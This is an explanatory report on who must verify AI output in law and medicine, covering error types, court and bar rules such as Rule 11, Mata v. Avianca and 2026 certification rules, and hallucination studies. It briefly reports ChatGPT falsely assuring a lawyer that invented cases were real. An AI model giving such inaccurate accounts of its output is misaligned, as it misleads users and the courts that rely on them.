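# Who must check AI output: the duties of professionals, their institutions and AI vendors

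## What does it mean to check an AI tool's output, and who could do it?

Lawyers use AI tools to find case law and draft court filings, and clinicians use them to spot illness and choose treatment. Some of the claims these tools produce are false and can do harm. A *verification duty* is an obligation, from law, professional rules or contract, to check a claim before acting on it or passing it on. Court records give some idea of how often nobody checks. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving false AI output by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year alone.

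Several parties could check an AI tool's output. The *vendor* makes or sells the tool; medical device law calls this company the manufacturer, and EU law calls it the provider. The *deployer* is the law firm, hospital or other institution that chooses the tool and sets the conditions of its use. The *professional user* is the lawyer, clinician or other licensed person who relies on the output. The people who receive the result could also check it, whether they are the court and the other side in a lawsuit or a patient.

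### A brief and a treatment recommendation

In a Delaware federal case, lawyers filed a brief containing legal authorities that AI had made up. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken the rules of professional conduct, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, who was local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and was not fined.

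With a brief like that, the vendor is best placed to examine the tool itself. It can inspect the model, the database behind it and the passages used in each answer, and it can run thousands of test questions. Only the vendor knows the full range of questions lawyers type in. But it usually knows little about the client's case or what the lawyer will do with the answer.

The law firm can try the tool on questions its lawyers have already researched, but this is slow. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research. They entered 202 questions by hand and graded the answers themselves. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, and Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to one product, granting it only after the first results came out. A firm that wants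 to know a tool's error rate would have to do much the same work.

The individual lawyer sees the answer and the documents the tool retrieved, can open every cited case, and knows the client's facts. The judge and the opposing lawyers have only the filed brief. They can look up what it cites but cannot tell from the brief whether anyone read the cases before filing. When the filer skips the check, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that courts agree these people are badly placed to do it.

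Suppose a hospital runs software that scores each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends treatment when the score is high. The manufacturer knows what data it used and how well the scores matched outcomes in its own tests. The hospital has records of what later happened to its own patients, which the manufacturer may lack, so it can compare old scores with actual sepsis cases. The clinician sees one score for one patient. She can examine that patient, repeat a blood test and reject a recommendation that plainly does not fit.

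Bedside checks of this kind can leave a bad tool in place for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when researchers validated it independently and found that it performed poorly. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it would give the higher score to the one who developed sepsis 63% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Routine use had not exposed the problem. Patients usually see neither the score nor the data behind it, and nobody on the ward has the role of challenging the score, as opposing counsel would in court.

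### Four kinds of error

A **fabricated source** is a case, statute or study that does not exist; lawyers speak of a fabricated citation. Looking it up finds the error. In Canada, where one free site covers the courts of every jurisdiction, a tribunal described the job as "a simple search on CanLII". American lawyers have a harder time, because the free collections have gaps. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 genuine citations returned nothing on CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions, and one AI checker (Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false. The case name and the reference number also have to match. One citation in their study named a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the volume and page belonged to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

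A **misdescribed source** exists but does not say what the output claims, so confirming that it exists will not reveal the error. Demir reports this defect in 933 of the 2,203 court matters. He also describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Magesh and colleagues give an example from an earlier Westlaw tool. Its answer presented a court as recognizing users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to open the case, read enough to follow the argument, check whether the case is still good law and compare it with the claim. This takes more work for longer opinions and has to be repeated for each citation.

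An AI tool can also draw a **wrong inference** from sound sources. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, was asked what an employee in the Eleventh Circuit (a federal appeals court in the American South) must prove when claiming retaliation for taking medical leave. Its answer called the point unsettled and cited real cases on different sides, but one of them was the most recent controlling decision and the others were older rulings from lower courts. A reader who looked up each case in turn could easily have missed the error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation supports a legal claim only if the authority fits the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. In medicine, a tool might read a blood test and quote a guideline correctly but apply the guideline to a patient whom it excludes. To catch such errors, someone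 with the relevant training has to redo the reasoning, which may take much of the effort the work would have required without the tool.

An **omission** leaves nothing on the page to look up. An AI summary of a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) can leave out the one admission that matters. To find the gap, a lawyer has to go back to the transcript and more or less redo the task, as a clinician does with a patient's chart. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats such failures as inherent to the technology and describes software that flags missing facts and unsupported claims for a person. Product design can also make errors harder to find. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product suppressed citations to overruled decisions, which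 would remove the reader's best clue where the claim was most likely to be false.

One document can contain several of these errors. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the West Virginia Supreme Court confronted an attorney over a filing with inaccuracies, misquotes and fabricated syllabus points, the numbered statements of law at the start of that court's opinions. Confirming that every cited case exists would have caught only some of these errors.

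Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave AI models search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but fewer than half of the passages it flagged were wrong. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000. Claude Code, a newer system running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but found 62.8% of the errors. All of the planted errors were in a citation or in the description of a cited case, so the test didn't measure how well the systems catch omissions or bad conclusions drawn from good cases, which take a human checker the most work to find.

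### Why the tools produce false claims

A language model learns the statistical patterns of text, and many facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Later training leaves many such errors in place because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

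Many professional tools first search a database and then feed the documents they find into the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes invented cases less common, and the typical error becomes citing a real document that does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it wrongly cited a source as support. By that measure, the commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions in 2024.

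The search may also miss the right case. Demir tested this situation by giving six language models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings (what a court decided on a point of law). The list left out the correct holding but included "none of these" as an option. The models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may well do better.

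In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found that, across eight retrieval systems, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. One of the better systems paired keyword search with GPT-5, and its answers about the EU's data protection regulation made about 18 separate claims on average. Only 1.5% of those claims lacked support, but one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim, and half of those answers contained exactly one. A person checking such an answer may therefore have to confirm many supported claims before finding the unsupported one.

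The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reports that false output had generally become less common since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical fields need. Progress on citations has been uneven. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, early ChatGPT models got around 25% of their case citations wrong. The best mid-2024 model got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. Prominent law firms were still filing false material in April 2026, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

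### Four obligations that people often confuse

Talk of "responsibility" for AI output can refer to any of four obligations:

- **Testing the tool before use** means finding out how often it fails, and on what, over many cases.
- **Checking each output** means confirming a particular claim in a particular matter. This is the verification duty.
- **Disclosing** means telling a court, client or patient that AI played a part. A lawyer can comply with a disclosure rule without having read a single cited case.
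- **Paying** means bearing the loss when harm follows.

One party may hold one of these without the others. The Delaware local counsel answered for errors in the brief but paid no fine. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the other lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for a clinician's mistake even if no one in its management saw the recommendation. A vendor can test its product thoroughly and still have no duty to check any individual answer.

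The split causes trouble when the person who must check the output doesn't have the test results. Magesh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no legal AI company had published the information lawyers needed about errors. Lawyers could either verify every proposition by hand, losing much of the time the tool had saved, or rely on a product whose risks they could not judge.

Medicine has a similar gap. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes with approval the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans. The paper regards accountability for harm from an AI-assisted diagnosis as legally unresolved. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how responsibility divides between the people and the system involved. How the parties should share these obligations is disputed.

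### Automation bias

A person can accept the duty to check an output, look at it and still miss the error. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion and give too little weight to contrary information. Bengio and colleagues report it in aviation and medical diagnosis, among other settings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two types of error it leads to. An *error of commission* is following incorrect automated advice, as when a doctor has the right dose in mind but changes it to the wrong one on the screen. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a shadow on a scan because the software did not mark it.

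The radiologist's error of omission is a human failure that begins with an omission by the software. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that, because of automation bias, clinicians will not independently recover a finding that the AI leaves out. The paper's own results concern models, so they do not test this prediction in clinicians.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites a systematic review of clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations) that identified the user's verification effort as one of the factors that shape the bias. Attorneys who filed false citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check carefully. When time is short, people are most likely to skip the slow checks, rereading the transcript and redoing the reasoning, but will probably still do a quick search for the case name.

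A lawyer's signature doesn't show whether the lawyer read the cited cases, and a clinician's click to accept a recommendation doesn't show whether the clinician checked it. The central question for any rule or contract that requires the human user to check AI output is whether the requirement leads to checks that find errors.

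## What do courts require of people who file AI-assisted documents?

American courts attached a duty to the signature on a filing long before lawyers had AI tools. Under the original 1938 version of Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certified that he had read the document, believed there was good ground for it and was not filing it for delay. Since 1983, the rule has also required the signer to form that belief after an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances".

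Under the current rule, anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal trial court vouches that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The signer also vouches that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will, and that the filing has no improper purpose. The rule binds people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and a law firm ordinarily shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also start sanctions proceedings by ordering the signer to explain.

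Rule 11 doesn't list particular checks a lawyer must make, such as opening every cited case. The committee that drafted the 1983 version explained that what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on factors such as how much time the signer had and whether the signer relied on another lawyer.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known test of Rule 11 against AI output came in 2023, in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. The brief cited several decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real,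 and it had answered yes.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent in his circuit at the time required him to find bad faith, so carelessness alone might not have been enough. He found bad faith largely in how the lawyers behaved after others questioned the cases they had cited, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had promptly admitted the truth. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, which argues against special AI rules, makes the ruling look broader than it was by describing the lawyers' offence as failing to read and verify the filing.

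### From judges' orders to general rules

Individual judges began writing their own requirements within days of the first news reports about *Mata*. Many combined a disclosure rule with a *certification*, a signed statement to the court that someone has made specified checks. The law firm Crowell's round-up, *judges ai orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*, shows how much the requirements varied. Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose generative AI use and certify that their citations were accurate. Chief Judge Randy Crane in Texas used a general order to remind filers of their existing duties.

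Some of the orders are detailed. One judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* in the District of Colorado requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If AI drafted any of the language, the certificate must confirm that a person checked that language for accuracy, even if someone later rewrote it. The District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026) instead lets the court impose requirements case by case. The court can make a party swear to how far it used AI, name the tool and mark the passages that came from it.

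Local requirements of this kind did not stop bad filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the Eastern District of Oklahoma found fabricated citations, quotations of nonexistent law and misstatements of law across eleven pleadings, one of which was a motion for sanctions. The requirements also differed from judge to judge, so careful lawyers had the extra work of learning each version.

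In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule on AI-assisted filings. It would have required lawyers and unrepresented filers to certify either that they had drafted the document without generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy (Strench, 2023). The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Two years later several other courts went ahead with rules of their own.

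### The rules of 2026

| Court | Whom the rule binds | What the filer must check | Disclosure of AI use | Possible sanctions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Everyone who signs a filing | Legal authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not required, and local courts may not require it | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, attorneys' fees, others | June 15, 2026 |
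| New York state courts | Attorneys who use AI | The paper contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Not required statewide; individual judges may set their own rules | Sanctions, payment of the other side's fees, professional discipline | June 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut state courts | Attorneys and self-represented filers | Citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced | Not reported | Up to loss of the case | Adopted 2026; start date not reported |
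| Tenth Circuit (federal appeals) | Attorneys and self-represented filers | Authorities exist, quotations and references are accurate, and cited decisions support the arguments | Depends on which filings need the certificate | Striking an argument or document, dismissing the appeal or affirming the ruling below, fines, fees, discipline | January 1, 2027 |

Florida's rule is the simplest. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida, on its own initiative, added one item to what signers of court documents vouch for. Signers had long vouched that they had read the document, had good grounds for it and were not filing it to cause delay, which is nearly the federal wording of 1938. They now also vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The court cited generative AI as the reason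 for the change, but the rule doesn't mention AI and applies equally to documents written without it.

An administrative order issued the same day, AOSC26-12, bars Florida courts from imposing their own disclosure and certification requirements by order, policy or practice. Several of the state's judicial circuits had adopted such requirements, which the court called reasonable but a "patchwork". Courts may still teach people about the risks of AI, warn them about sanctions and control how their own employees use AI. The amendment took effect 18 days after the court issued it, and the public could comment only afterwards, until August 11.

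New York's rule, Part 161, covers only papers prepared with AI. According to *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026), from the state bar association (NYSBA), attorneys may use AI without disclosing it, but must carefully review the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. NYSBA warns that a single AI-generated falsehood can expose a lawyer to sanctions. It also suggests the same care with AI-assisted work for depositions, since that material often ends up in court filings. Individual judges can adopt the model rule included in Part 161, write their own or add none.

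Connecticut's judges adopted a requirement that attorneys and people representing themselves independently verify evidence produced by generative AI as well as citations and authorities, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A filer must therefore verify any exhibit that an AI tool produced.

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, requires filers to confirm that a human checked the document before filing. They must also ensure that every authority exists, that quotations and references are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. The court may act on its own initiative or at a party's request. It is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. It opened the proposal for comment in September and published the final version on November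 20. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the fullest account.

### Does the Tenth Circuit's certificate cover every filing?

Accounts of the rule differ on whether it covers every filing or only AI-assisted ones. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes mandatory review of filings "that use artificial intelligence". The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи, створені за допомогою ШІ* (2026), described the September proposal as limited in the same way. РАПСИ also introduces the rule as one about AI-assisted documents, but doesn't repeat that limit when it lists what filers must confirm. Its list includes requirements that clearly apply to every filing, such as having no improper purpose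 and basing factual claims on the record. The narrower reading has more support in these accounts, but they don't settle the question.

If only AI-assisted filings need the certificate, the rule is also a disclosure rule, because attaching a certificate reveals to the court and the other side that the filer used AI. Filers must then decide what counts as using AI, which is hard now that the main legal research services have it built in. A lawyer who reads a generated summary at the top of a search page and then writes the brief unaided could reasonably be unsure whether that counts. A filer who leaves the certificate out, honestly or not, does not make the specific promise it contains. Requiring a certificate on every filing, as Florida's rule does, would avoid these problems, but it would add one more standard sentence that lawyers may stop reading.

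The requirement of a *human* check has a clearer minimum, which is that a person must look at the sources before anyone signs the brief. Running the brief through a second AI tool cannot satisfy it, though software of the kind Liu and colleagues tested can help by flagging suspicious citations. In its account, РАПСИ does not specify who must do this check or whether that person needs legal training.

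### Which errors the wording reaches

All four rules cover citations to cases that do not exist, but they differ on real cases that do not say what the filing claims. New York's statewide duty concerns "fabricated or fictitious" material, which includes an invented quotation but does not obviously include a real decision cited for something it never held. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" may mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or it may also mean that the case supports the point. The Tenth Circuit's rule, as РАПСИ reports it, plainly requires checking that the case supports the point.

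The difference would matter when someone corrects a filing. Suppose a lawyer learns that a sentence quoted from a decision appears nowhere in it, so she deletes the quotation marks but keeps the sentence and the citation. The brief no longer contains a false quotation, and the cited case is real. But if the court never held what the sentence claims, a judge who relies on the brief is as badly misled as before. The corrected brief would arguably pass in New York, and in Florida on the narrow reading, but it would fail a rule that requires the decision to support the argument.

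A wrong inference from sound sources is harder to catch under any of these rules. A filer using the medical-leave answer from Lexis+ AI could have quoted every case correctly, and each case might have supported the sentence that cited it, but the answer wrongly treated the controlling decision as one view among several. According to InternetUA's summary of the Tenth Circuit proposal, a human had to verify, among other things, the accuracy of the "legal analysis", which would cover this mistake. РАПСИ's summary of the final rule does not list legal analysis separately.

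Rule 11, which predates language models, is better suited to such a case. Under it, a lawyer certifies that existing law supports the argument, and a reasonable inquiry would normally turn up the controlling decision. Florida's older requirement of "good grounds" could apply in a similar way. The specific checks introduced in 2026 therefore cover less than the general duties do.

The specific checks are, however, easier to enforce. Under Florida's new item, a judge can look up the cited case, whereas Rule 11 requires the judge to decide what inquiry was reasonable and, in some courts, what the lawyer was thinking. Florida's signer also vouches without qualification that the authorities exist, but vouches for good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". On the plain wording, a lawyer who searched diligently and was still fooled has made a false representation,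 though the judge may decide not to punish it.

Lawyers saw the danger of narrow checks early on. In an email included in the comments collected by the Fifth Circuit (2024), Gary Sasso of the firm Carlton Fields called the court's proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". He expected lawyers to have ChatGPT write the brief and then send a first-year associate to confirm that the authorities existed and were accurately reported, without anyone thinking through the argument. His complaint was a little unfair, because the proposal also required review of the legal analysis. It fits Florida's 2026 wording better. He may still have been right about how lawyers would behave, since an associate with a deadline can finish a citation check and show that it is done, while a review of "legal analysis" has no obvious end.

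None of the specific checks directly addresses omissions. A brief can cite five real cases accurately and leave out a sixth that defeats its argument. Lawyers have a separate ethical duty to tell the court about controlling authority against their client, but people who represent themselves do not.

### Who has to do the checking

A rule can require a check without requiring the signer to do it. The Fifth Circuit's proposal would have accepted review by "a human". The Colorado order accepts "the filer or another human", so on its wording a paralegal or junior colleague could review the text. Under the Kansas order, by contrast, the court can require the filer to certify that he or she *personally* verified each authority. Florida requires each signer to vouch for having read the document and for its citations, but doesn't specify who must look them up.

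A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, even if someone else did the work. In Mata, LoDuca's trust in Schwartz did not protect him. The federal District Court in Kansas applied the same principle to a larger team representing a company called Lexos. It ordered every Lexos attorney named in the signature blocks of two defective filings to explain why they should not be sanctioned. The court found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing papers with fabricated and misrepresented authority, but it released one of them from any further sanction.

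Local counsel are a hard case for this principle. A lawyer from outside a district often needs a local lawyer to join the filing, and that lawyer may see the document only an hour before the deadline. The Delaware magistrate judge who spared local counsel a fine and the Kansas judge who released one Lexos attorney each kept the finding of a violation separate from the penalty. Separating the two seems sensible. If each signer could fully rely on the others, five lawyers could sign a brief without any of them having opened the cases, but making all five read every case would multiply the client's bill. Holding every signer responsible and then adjusting the penalty at least gives the last one a reason to ask who checked the cases.

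The client can suffer as well. РАПСИ reports that the Tenth Circuit may sanction the signing lawyer, the client, or both. Rule 11, by contrast, forbids courts from fining a client for legal arguments that the law does not support. Clients seldom have the training to check a citation, yet even a court that never fines them can hurt them by striking an argument or dismissing the appeal.

### England and Wales

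English judges established a similar duty through their power to supervise lawyers, without a new procedural rule. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the Divisional Court of the High Court heard two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the second, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

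The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, so the court rejected the solicitor's excuse. The court listed its possible responses, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators.

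The judges in *Ayinde* also expected more of institutions than the American rules of 2026 do. They thought that guidance alone had failed, so they called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings would look at whether they had. Rule 11 makes a firm share the blame after a violation, but does not require it to set up a system for checking. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since consulted on whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents needs formal rules.

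### Do courts need new rules at all?

Critics of the American rules think the rules repeat duties that lawyers already have. Law Week Colorado cites Mata and a Colorado disciplinary judge's suspension of a lawyer in November 2023 over fictitious ChatGPT citations, neither of which depended on an AI-labeling rule. In 2025 the federal court in Colorado sanctioned two more attorneys over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. Barnes & Thornburg's *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025) presents that ruling as an ordinary use of Rule 11. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's proposal largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the certificate itself. One party might demand to know whether the other had really used AI, and the court would have to spend time on that instead of the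 case.

The Tenth Circuit's own record partly supports the critics, because the court could already punish false citations before it wrote the new rule. In December 2025, it upheld the dismissal of employment claims brought by Rashonna Moore, who had no lawyer, and said it would alternatively dismiss her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that two months later the court fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over nonexistent cases in the appeal of her own suit against Frontier Airlines, and sent its decision to the disciplinary authorities. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, did not dispute that lawyers already had to check their filings. According to InternetUA, he said the court adopted the rule because it kept seeing AI-assisted documents that filers had not checked.

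Supporters of the new rules can point to people without lawyers, who are bound by the Florida, Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules but not by the ethics codes. But Rule 11 already covered unrepresented parties in federal trial courts, and Moore's appeal shows that an appeals court could reach them too. The new wording mainly gives them notice. Someone who has never studied law can hardly guess what "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" involves, but can understand an instruction to make sure that each case exists. Rule 11 also does not govern appeals, so an appeals court that wants a signature to carry specific promises needs another rule.

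Uniformity is a good argument for Florida's approach, because the state's supreme court abolished local requirements when it added the statewide one. A Florida lawyer now has only one sentence to learn. New York still lets judges set their own rules, so lawyers there must look up each judge's. The federal courts are not close to a single rule either. The Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* lists the national changes under consideration, and Civil Rule 11 is not among them. From January 2027, a Denver lawyer may have to sign one AI certificate for a trial judge and a differently worded one on appeal.

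## What do bar associations and legal regulators tell lawyers to check?

Professional conduct rules apply to everything a lawyer does for a client. That includes much work that no judge sees, such as writing advice letters, drafting contracts and negotiating settlements, which the certification rules for court filings don't cover. A lawyer who breaks a conduct rule can be reprimanded, suspended or lose their license, even if nobody filed anything in court.

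In the United States, each state's highest court usually adopts these rules. Most states follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that cannot discipline anyone. The ABA and the state bars also publish ethics opinions that interpret the rules. The opinions are advisory, but disciplinary authorities often consult them.

Discipline normally starts with a complaint, so somebody has to notice the error. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look for false citations in a brief, but an advice letter may go only to the client, who usually can't tell a good citation from a bad one. In *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, a report to the State Bar of California's trustees, Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) mention three AI discipline matters that the bar publicized in April 2026. They involved fabricated authorities in court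 filings, where an error is easiest to catch.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in July 2024. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI and adds no new ones.

The duty of **competence** requires a lawyer to have a reasonable, current understanding of what the particular AI tool can and can't do. Relying on its output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" can breach the duty. Lawyers also may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim.

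How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself, comparing them with the summaries and finding the summaries accurate. The committee added that output from a tool designed for legal work, or from one doing a narrow job such as generating ideas, may need less review, particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives her good reason to trust it.

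In the contract example, testing the tool beforehand replaces some of the checking of each output. That is sensible for a thousand contracts, but the committee did not set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. If the lawyer tests the tool on 50 randomly chosen contracts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or nearly 60 bad summaries in a thousand. If one of those summaries leaves out a clause that lets a supplier end the contract when the company is sold, the client may find out only after buying the company. A test also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

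The committee's remark about tools designed for legal work has weaker support. Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial legal research tools they tested often hallucinated, so the fact that a tool was designed for legal work is a poor reason to check its output less.

The duty of **candor** to the court is stricter. Before submitting material, lawyers must review the AI output, including its analysis and citations, and correct errors. The committee's list of errors includes misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority. The committee made no exception here for a tool that has passed an earlier test.

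State bodies have since built on the opinion. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* cites it for the principle that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work, whatever tools they use. The ABA's AI task force has finished its work and is handing it to the association's Center for Innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026).

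Newer guidance pays more attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon lawyers may let agents talk to prospective clients if the lawyers meet conditions that include understanding how the agents work. A lawyer can't realistically check each message in a live conversation before the prospective client reads it, so the firm has to rely on testing the agent, limiting what it may discuss and reading transcripts afterwards.

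### Must a lawyer check every output?

Regulators agree that lawyers are responsible for the finished work, that they should have some understanding of the tool, and that someone should check citations before a court sees them. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) put the first principle into the introduction to the state's conduct rules. Under the change, a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" may face discipline for a resulting violation. Indirect use presumably includes AI built into another product.

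Bar associations and regulators differ more on how much of the remaining output a lawyer must check. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, tells lawyers to verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all research done by generative AI, and compares this to reviewing a paralegal's work. Rhode Island's Supreme Court went further in its interim guidelines of June 2026, which appear in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a meeting of its conduct-rules committee. A Rhode Island lawyer must review all generative AI output, verify citations and statements of fact or law, and revise misleading arguments before submitting or filing any work product made with it. The guidelines use the word "must" but do not have the force of law.

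California has the most demanding guidance. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Systems that do more on their own need more oversight. Lawyers must also reassess a tool periodically because updates can change it, so a California lawyer could not rely indefinitely on a test like the one in the ABA's example.

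In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider moving such principles into the comments that accompany its conduct rules. The first draft, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) read "any output" literally, as meaning every output.

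Read literally, that wording would be unworkable. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments and uses one would also have to verify the nine she discarded. If an AI tool sorts 50,000 documents in a lawsuit by relevance, each label is an output, and checking them all would mean reviewing every document by hand. Litigators already check such work by sampling. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved computer-assisted document review under a plan that used samples to test the results.

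After public comments, the State Bar of California issued a softer version in June. It asks for professional judgment about "all aspects" of using the technology, including inputs and outputs, but requires verification only for legal authorities. Lawyers would have to confirm that a case exists and that the citation is accurate when they cite it to a client or to the other side in a negotiation, no longer only when they cite it to a court. For courts, the draft also covers authorities that are misstated or taken out of context. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists another round of comments, open until January 12, 2027, and the Supreme Court would have to adopt any change.

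The California legislature moved faster, and the governor signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026. Most California bills take effect the following January 1. *SB 574* (2026), as posted on GovBuddy, requires attorneys who use generative AI in legal work to take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material they use. They must also disclose the AI use to the court in documents they submit. Florida's Supreme Court, by contrast, has barred the state's local courts from requiring such disclosure.

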